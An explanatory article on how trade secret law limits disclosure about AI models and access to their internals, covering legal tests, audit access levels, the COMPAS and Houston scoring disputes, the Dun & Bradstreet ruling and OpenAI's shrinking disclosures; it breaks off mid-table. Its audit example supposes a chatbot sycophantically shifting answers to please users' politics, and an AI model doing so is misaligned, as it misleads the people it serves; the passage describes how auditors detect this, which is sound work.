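# Trade secrecy and AI: how commercial confidentiality limits disclosure about models and access to their internals

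## What trade secrets are, and what AI developers keep secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Examples include recipes, customer lists and manufacturing processes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on trade secret law. They withhold facts about how they made a model, such as the text it learned from and the amount of computing they used. Many also withhold the model itself. For example, customers of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, can send questions to its leading models over the internet but cannot inspect their internals.

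Researchers, regulators and people harmed by an AI system often want information about the model and access to its internals, because otherwise they can't check many of the developer's claims. Developers object that rivals would see the same information. The strength of that objection depends on what the law protects and what a rival would gain from the information.

### The legal test

The international standard comes from Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members must protect information that meets three tests. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps, given the circumstances, to keep it secret. The article protects against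 dishonest conduct such as breach of contract or breach of confidence, and against third parties who acquire the information knowing of the breach.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats the three tests almost word for word. The American definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), took its present form with the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It requires information to have actual or potential economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Since the 2016 Act, those others have been people who could profit from the information, rather than the public. For an AI developer, they are mainly other AI developers, so a training technique that every leading laboratory already uses is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it.

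A trade secret can be made up of public information. The TRIPS test applies to information as a whole, or to the exact way its parts fit together. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, allows a compilation of public information to qualify. A company that gathered its training text from public web pages may therefore claim the collection as its secret: which pages it took, which it threw out, and in what proportions it mixed the rest. But neither the American instruction nor the European directive lets an employer claim the skill an engineer builds up on the job.

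### How a company loses a secret, and how it can share one

Publishing a trade secret ends the right to it, because the right consists only of exclusive knowledge. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto challenged a U.S. law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and publish safety data from the company's applications. The Supreme Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the competitive edge it gives, and that a holder who reveals it to people under no duty of confidence loses the property right. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data itself.

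Monsanto won only in part, though. Between October 1972 and September 1978 the statute had promised confidentiality, so publishing trade secrets submitted in those years could amount to a taking of property, for which the government would owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before or after that period. After 1978, the company knew that the agency might publish its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. An AI disclosure law would likewise be easier to defend against a takings claim if the government announced its terms in advance than if it broke a promise of secrecy afterwards.

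A trade secret survives when its holder reveals it to someone obliged to keep it, as Chief Justice Warren Burger explained in the US Supreme Court's decision in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). The case concerned synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began its research in 1949, spent more than a million dollars, and by 1966 could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Some of its employees, all of whom had signed confidentiality agreements, then left for a new rival, Bicron, which was founded in August 1969 and had a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Harshaw had not lost its secrets by telling its staff. The trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed, and the Supreme Court reinstated that order.

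A developer that shows its training records to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement likewise keeps its trade secret, though the auditor might breach the agreement. Employees pose a similar risk, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, suggest that it may be greater, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential" but still want auditors to see the inside of models, the training process and the allocation of computing power. They point out that companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. An argument for keeping information from the public therefore doesn't settle whether an auditor should see it.

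### Fair discovery, patents and copyright

Trade secret law in both the United States and the European Union allows a company to discover a competitor's secret independently or to reverse engineer it, which means studying the finished product to work out how it was made. But someone who steals a secret cannot defend themselves by showing that it could have been reverse engineered, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*.

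Selling a product normally exposes it to this sort of study. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, the law professor Camilla Hrdy discusses how a company can keep generative AI secret while selling it to the public. This is possible partly because customers send questions to a distant server and never hold anything they could take apart. Much of the remaining protection comes from contracts. According to Rutgers Law's summary of Hrdy's argument, the makers of closed products such as ChatGPT add terms of use that restrict reverse engineering and even include noncompete provisions. European law permits such contracts, although other laws may limit them.

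A rival could breach a developer's terms of use without stealing a trade secret. It might do this through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. In February 2025 Hrdy and three professors at Temple University discussed whether the developers of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had broken OpenAI's terms, or perhaps taken its trade secrets as well. Rutgers Law reported the discussion without answering the question.

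Under TRIPS, a patent applicant must instead disclose the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. In return, the patent lasts at least twenty years from filing and binds even people who later make the same invention independently. In *Kewanee*, Burger called patent law a barrier and trade secret law a sieve, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone with a patentable invention would rely on trade secrecy. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but not with that prediction. A trade secret has no expiry date, and he thought an inventor who means to use the invention rather than license it may well prefer one. Marshall's view seems more accurate for AI training methods, because a patent would disclose the method to every rival, and the owner would struggle to find out whether any of them was using it inside a private data centre.

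Under TRIPS, copyright protects expression but not ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts. A developer's training code is protected as a literary work, but a rival who reads about the training method can write new code without infringing the copyright. A developer that publishes its method therefore usually cannot stop others from using it.

### What a developer holds

To see what there is to protect, it helps to know roughly how a model comes about. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of a design, called its architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The developer's software runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and calculates for every weight how a tiny change would alter the error. These calculated values are the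 gradients. The software then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Training repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. When training stops, the weights stay as they are. Together they are the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Activations are the temporary, intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to another. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it.

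The entries below are inferences from what each item is for. No developer has confirmed them.

| What the developer holds | What a rival gains by seeing it | How the secret passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knowledge of which sources are worth collecting or licensing; with the files, a ready-made training set | The list of sources by reading, the data itself by copying |
| Data processing | Filters and mixtures that work, without the cost of failed trials | Reading |
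| Training methods | The order of stages, the settings and the rewards, which together make a recipe | Reading |
| Compute figures (how many chips ran, and for how long) | An estimate of the developer's costs, efficiency and next step | Reading; one number may be enough |
| Architecture | A design to rebuild | Reading |
| Weights | The finished model, ready to run or modify | Copying |
| Activations | Clues to how the model represents what it has learned; in bulk, material for imitating it | Mostly copying |
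| Reasoning traces | Worked examples for distillation | A few by reading, a useful training set by copying |
| Internal test results | The model's weak points, and approaches that turned out to be dead ends | Reading |

The right-hand column matters for oversight because someone who reads a compute figure can remember it, but someone who spends a month examining weights on the developer's own machines leaves with nothing a competitor could run. Casper and colleagues accordingly argue that auditors can study a model closely while its weights stay on the company's servers. They also note that sharing a small fraction of the weights would probably do little harm, but that certain combinations of weights and activations might let a recipient reconstruct the model's parameters. An auditor with full access to the internals will presumably also learn the architecture, which can be remembered just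 as a compute figure can.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up secrecy for the weights and the architecture. It may keep the training data and methods secret, and many of the items in the table can still be protected as trade secrets.

### Three levels of access

The access a developer gives outside testers strongly affects what they can learn about a model. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. An auditor might, for example, need to find out whether a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it changes its answers on a topic such as tax policy to please users who have mentioned that they are conservative or liberal.

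With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Suppose she writes a few thousand pairs of questions, identical except for the user's politics, and compares the answers. If the answers shift, she has found a fault, but if they don't, she knows only that her questions didn't reveal one.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect and change the model's weights, activations and gradients. She runs the same pairs, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them alone. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no representation of the user's politics to tailor its answers to, and that is better evidence of good behaviour than any number of uneventful conversations. It isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might have succeeded, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect. If the classifier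 succeeds, that proves only that the activations contain information about the user's politics. The auditor can then alter those activations and see whether the answer changes. She can also use the gradients to search for inputs that trigger the fault, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns.

With outside-the-box access, an auditor can see how the company built and deployed the model through its data, code, methods, and internal test results. She might discover that the company rewarded answers its human raters liked and that the raters were an unrepresentative group, or that staff ran their own sycophancy test months ago and recorded the results. Full access to the weights would not show her any of this, but outside-the-box access does not let her experiment on the model, so she needs both to find a fault and trace it to a decision somebody made.

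Auditors can also be given intermediate levels of access. Grey-box access exposes some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any computation on the internals remotely but cannot copy the weights. This comes close to directly resolving the trade secret concern, but Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has fully worked out how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure enough.

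Cen and Alur (2024) have more confidence in black-box access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they argue that it should be the minimum for any audit because it exposes no proprietary algorithm or data, the same test works on different systems, and the findings clearly reflect the system's own behaviour. They grant that it does not reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. This minimum seems right, but a developer already selling a model concedes little by accepting it, since every paying customer has black-box access.

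### The commercial reason and its neighbours

Companies seldom cite commercial secrecy as their only reason for withholding information. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, list objections that sceptics of transparency have raised, including harm to trade secrets, data privacy, system security and public safety. They also note that copyright holders want to be notified and paid when developers use their work, which gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data.

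These reasons are easiest to separate by whom the developer is worried about. The commercial worry is about rivals, and the security worry is about attackers who would break into the system or manipulate it. The misuse worry is about people who would use the model's abilities to do harm, for instance by removing its safeguards once they had the weights. The privacy reason is to protect people whose personal details are in the training data or in users' conversations. The copyright worry is that authors and publishers might sue if they learned what the data contained.

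Each reason also has its own limits. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor can address much of the commercial concern, and removing personal details can often address the privacy concern. On security, Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows its design. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system may slow an attacker down, but object to relying on it. Fear of copyright claims is the hardest reason to reconcile with trade secret law, because the European directive presupposes a legitimate interest in confidentiality and shields people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

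A company may combine several of these reasons in a single sentence. For example, if a developer said it was withholding details of its training data to protect its business and its users, it could mean protecting the business from competitors or from lawsuits, and protecting users' privacy or protecting them from hackers. Researchers also combine reasons, as when Casper and colleagues warn that leaks could compromise trade secrets and could endanger the public by enabling misuse. Both may well be true of a model's weights, but a leaked list of the newspapers a developer has licensed is very unlikely to endanger the public.

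## Proprietary scoring software and the first disputes over secret algorithms

The first disputes over secret algorithms involved software much simpler than chatbots. By the early 2010s, American public agencies were buying software that turned facts about a person into a score, such as a defendant's risk of committing another crime or a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The vendors treated their formulas as trade secrets. Some of the people scored stood to lose their liberty or their jobs, and they went to court because they could not find out how the software had calculated their scores.

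### Loomis and the COMPAS score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS uses information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

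In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that his COMPAS score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe would not reveal how it weighted the factors. He also objected that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. Neither he nor the state could inspect the software to settle whether it counted being male as a risk factor, as Loomis believed, or only compared men with other men, as the state believed.

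Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had never seen. The Wisconsin justices found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. It included a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other evidence contradicted the score. The court therefore upheld the sentence, with no dissents.

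This reasoning addresses only some of the ways a score can be wrong. A defendant who checks the answers can find a miscounted arrest but not a programming error or a formula that gives arrests too much weight. Even an error he can find may be hard to challenge. In *Code of Silence* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Wexler described Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS questionnaire after a parole board had turned him down. Without the formula's weights, he could not show how much the mistake had affected his score.

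The Wisconsin court did limit the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry these warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
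- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, to help with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

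The warning about secrecy doesn't help a judge much, because she learns that information is missing but not whether to trust the score more or less as a result. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, so the justices in *Loomis* were able to leave open what a court should do when a secret score decides the outcome. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

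### The Houston teachers

Houston gave scores much more weight. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The district sorted the results into five bands, and a drop from −1.99 to −2.01 was enough to put a teacher in the lowest. In 2012 it made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a target of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

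SAS did not disclose its code and methods to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than an individual teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the results. The scores also depended on one another. If the district corrected one teacher's data, it had to pay for a new analysis of all the teachers, which might change every other score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to verify her own.

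The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed its procedural due process claim to go forward. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith thought the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores. The district objected that due process did not empower the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

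The teachers lost their other claims, partly because the Constitution lets a government use a blunt measure of performance if it has some rational basis. The parties settled later that year, before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standards Smith had set out.

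Neither court made a vendor reveal anything, but they differed over who should bear the consequences of the secrecy. In Wisconsin it was the defendant, and in Houston it was the public agency. This is partly because the facts differed, since Loomis's judge had disclaimed reliance on the score, while Houston had written scores into its dismissal policy. The Houston approach still seems fairer, because a public agency chooses the software and can insist on a contract that allows outside checks, while the people it scores have no part in the negotiation.

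### Auditing COMPAS from its results

Two months before the *Loomis* decision, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS that did not need the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It then matched the scores to public criminal records to see who had been arrested again within two years.

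ProPublica compared errors across 7,214 defendants, counting a score of five or more as a prediction of reoffending. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, with similar accuracy for black defendants (64%) and white defendants (67%), but its mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica had built the dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on these error rates.

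Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant much the same for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures partly support this, since 63% of black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with higher scores. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't be equally reliable for both and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, whether or not its formula is public.

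Disclosing the COMPAS formula would have helped explain the racial gap in its results. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe described the basics of the formula to ProPublica but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The reporters therefore had to build a statistical model of the scores, in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, ages and later offences. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that other assumptions about the hidden formula gave a different answer, and that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, a dispute Northpointe could have settled by releasing the calculations.

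### How much the secret was worth

The secrecy would be easier to defend if the formula predicted crime much better than anything public. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested this on 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. They recruited 400 people online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice, and showed each one 50 short descriptions of defendants. The descriptions included age, sex, current charge and previous offences, but not race, and participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

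Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), statistically the same as the 65.2% that COMPAS achieved. The mistakes also followed a familiar pattern:

| Error rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
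|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: wrongly rated higher risk | 40% | 25% |
| Pooled participants: wrongly predicted to reoffend | 37% | 27% |
| COMPAS: wrongly rated low risk | 31% | 48% |
| Pooled participants: wrongly predicted not to reoffend | 29% | 40% |

People who did not know a defendant's race produced a similar gap, so the racial difference in errors need not come from anything specific to Northpointe's formula. Dressel and Farid then built a simple statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS. In *Loomis*, Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model with four variables also did about as well as COMPAS.

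Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed COMPAS. They had written that it used 137 inputs, but the company said that most of those belonged to a separate assessment of offenders' needs and that the risk score used only six. The company also suspected that they had tested their two-factor model on the data used to build it, which would overstate its accuracy. Dressel and Farid had held back a fifth of the cases for testing, but these came from the same county, so the company was right that nobody had validated the model elsewhere. The company took the two-factor model's similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS worked well.

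Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but human judgement did worse in three other datasets. In one, which covered violent crime in Broward County, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time if they learned after each guess whether it was correct, and only 60% if they did not. The finding about untrained people therefore depends heavily on the conditions, but the finding about simple models held up better. Lin and colleagues fitted a basic statistical model to the facts given to participants. It was right 68% of the time on the original data, against 65% for COMPAS, and matched COMPAS at 89% on violent crime. However, only 11% of the defendants in the violent crime data committed a violent crime, so predicting that none of them would do so would have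 been about as accurate.

These results suggest that the public would have lost very little predictive power if a court had ordered disclosure. They don't prove that the formula falls outside trade secret law, because a secret formula can have commercial value without predicting better than a public one. For instance, a rival that learned the formula could use it to win the same contracts. Secrecy also kept basic facts in dispute. Five years after the company said that the score had six inputs, *Psychological AI*, a 2023 article on the design of algorithms, still described COMPAS as using more than 130 undisclosed variables.

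### The case for disclosure and the vendors' reply

Disclosure does not always make a system understandable. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, which can produce a model with so many interacting parts that even specialists can't work out how it reaches its outputs. A court can order disclosure, and the person affected can hire an expert to read the code, but neither will make a large neural network intelligible. If equivant's account is right, COMPAS was opaque mainly because of secrecy, and an expert could probably have explained its six weighted inputs to a judge in a few minutes.

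In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argued that courts should not recognise the trade secret privilege in criminal trials at all. This rule of evidence can let a company withhold relevant information from a court altogether. In 2015, for example, a California appeals court allowed the maker of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA, to withhold its source code from Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had charged with a murder committed in 1977. She argued that a judge could instead order the defence to keep the code confidential and use it only for the case. Because the defendant is hardly ever a business rival, such an order should give the vendor most of the protection it legitimately needs. The privilege, by contrast, invites companies to claim secrecy for information that is merely embarrassing.

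Rudin, a computer scientist, went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wanted agencies to stop using secret or unintelligible models for such decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her simple model for the Broward County data predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences, and otherwise predicts none. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also distrusted software that produces explanations for a closed model, because outsiders don't know when an explanation differs from the model, and one that always matched could replace the model.

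Vendors mainly reply that nobody will pay to develop a product that rivals can copy. Mark Perlin, the founder of the company behind TrueAllele, told the California court that disclosure would cause the company irreparable harm for this reason, and the Houston district made a similar argument on behalf of SAS. This is a fair objection to publishing the code. It is a weaker objection to showing the code to an expert under a court order, though a DNA expert might also consult for a competitor. The argument looks weak for risk scores. ProPublica noted that many states had built their own tools and academics had written several more, so the supply did not depend on trade secrets. The argument is stronger for products that cost far more to develop and that no public agency would build for itself.

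### Explanations that leave the model closed

Other researchers accepted that companies would keep their models closed and looked for useful information to give people anyway. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed one method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. The company finds one by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that produces the desired result:

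minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The distance d measures how much x′ differs from x. The software raises the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Suppose a bank uses this secret rule, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 4 × debt − 20 × missed payments

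In a simple example, a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant gets 80 points for her €40,000 income, but loses 40 for her €10,000 debt and 20 for one missed payment. Her score is 20, so the bank refuses her. She would have reached 40 with an income of €50,000, with debts of €5,000, or with no missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring each change against how much that item usually varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and debts by €2,500, the debt change is twice as large as the income change. Leaving aside the missed payment, which she can't undo, the bank would tell her the smaller change, "If your income had been €50,000, you would have received the loan."

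She now has a target to work towards, and grounds to complain if the bank has her income wrong. She still doesn't know whether the rule is a good one, and has to trust that the bank really used it. The bank's secret isn't perfectly safe either, because a competitor that knew the score was a weighted sum of these three items could reconstruct the entire lending rule from the three alternatives above. Each answer would reveal less about a more complicated model, which unfortunately rewards banks for complexity.

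Documentation can also describe a system without disclosing its internals. Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The creator of a dataset answers standard questions about why and how it was collected, what it contains and what people should use it for. Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card states the intended uses and reports test results separately for different groups, so a card for COMPAS would have shown the gap that ProPublica found through its own analysis. Where the training data are proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues asked only for basic details of how groups are represented in them. But companies fill in their own datasheets and model cards, and readers usually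 can't check them.

An outside auditor can check some of a scoring tool's results without seeing its formula. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires a yearly independent test of whether automated hiring tools disadvantage particular groups, and a public summary of the findings. Such a test can find a disparity, but a rejected applicant still won't know why the tool rejected her.

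### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Europe's highest court has since ruled on what a company with a secret formula must disclose to the people it scores. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. The information it had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

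An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated under the same rule. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that CK has a right to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula, which she could not be expected to understand, nor a description of every step would satisfy that right. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

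If a company believes the required information contains a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose to them. This has to be done case by case, so the judges rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The authority or court also can't let the company withhold all the information. The risk of leaks from the authority is limited because its staff have a duty of professional secrecy under the GDPR.

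This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. It also partly addresses the weakness of counterfactual explanations, because an authority that can see the formula can check whether the company's account is true. But the authority will need enough technical skill to do so, and CK may have to rely on its judgement about evidence she never sees. The Vienna court had asked what rights she should have in that situation, and the Court of Justice did not specify them.

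## How developers stopped publishing data, methods and compute, 2019 to 2025

Northpointe and SAS never published the formulas behind their scores. Developers of large language models initially published details of their models, because many of their researchers came from universities and had built their reputations by publishing. Until about 2022, a leading laboratory usually announced a new model in a paper that gave the model's size, its main sources of training text and often the amount of computing used to train it. By 2025, most leading commercial developers disclosed very little of this about their best models.

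### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model, the training code and the dataset. It cited misuse rather than competition, saying it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The accompanying paper still described the model's architecture and gave its size, 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It also explained how OpenAI had collected about eight million web pages by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. It did not state how much computing the training used.

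OpenAI described GPT-2 in enough detail for others to copy it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, recreated the dataset and released a model of the same size, using roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A developer that withholds its weights but publishes its method may therefore stay ahead for only a few months, at least when the model is cheap to train.

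OpenAI disclosed even more in its May 2020 paper on GPT-3, including the number of parameters (175 billion) and the share of training text that came from each of five collections. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from an enlarged version of the GPT-2 collection, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI did not identify the books, but it did publish the training compute, 3.14 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications).

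Researchers can check that figure with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token and each parameter, training takes about six operations: two to make a prediction and four to calculate the gradients. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (parameters, tokens and total operations) can estimate the third, so a developer that wants to keep one secret must also withhold at least one of the others.

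### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in publicly available and licensed text, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The report gives no further details of the architecture, including the number of parameters, or of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

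The company did want to show that it could predict the results of a very expensive training run in advance. Its staff trained smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the published chart measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own total, so GPT-4 sits at 1 and readers cannot tell how much compute it used. OpenAI also left out the values of a, b and c, which rivals could have used to estimate how much a model would improve with more compute.

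Secrecy about the training data also makes test results harder to interpret, because a model may do well on a test if the questions were in that data. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI searched the training data for exam questions, calculated a second score without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two. It also found that it had accidentally mixed part of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of the results. These precautions were sensible, but nobody outside the company could repeat the checks without the data.

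Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that many companies wanted to build the same thing, and that safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change. He called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake, saying it made no sense to give away a technology that would eventually become extremely powerful. He considered training data a kind of technology, and said OpenAI withheld information about it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when The Verge asked whether he could rule out pirated material in the data.

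OpenAI's leaders had expected to share less of their research over time. In a January 2016 email, which the company published in 2024 during a dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk, Sutskever wrote that it would be fine not to share the science once OpenAI got closer to building powerful AI. He thought sharing was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. In its public charter of 2018, the company said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and did not mention competition as a reason.

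There is a reasonable safety argument for withholding methods. In its safety document for GPT-4, OpenAI warned that a race between developers could lower safety standards, and publishing detailed methods would help others join that race. But it's hard to see how a parameter count alone would help anyone misuse the model, and OpenAI published that number for GPT-2, when misuse was its main worry. Sutskever therefore seems right to rank competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

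### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also disclosed less in 2023, though in different ways. The table shows what each developer disclosed about the largest version of each model when it published the model's paper.

| Model | Parameters | Data sources | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | 1.5 billion | About 8 million web pages linked from Reddit | Not disclosed |
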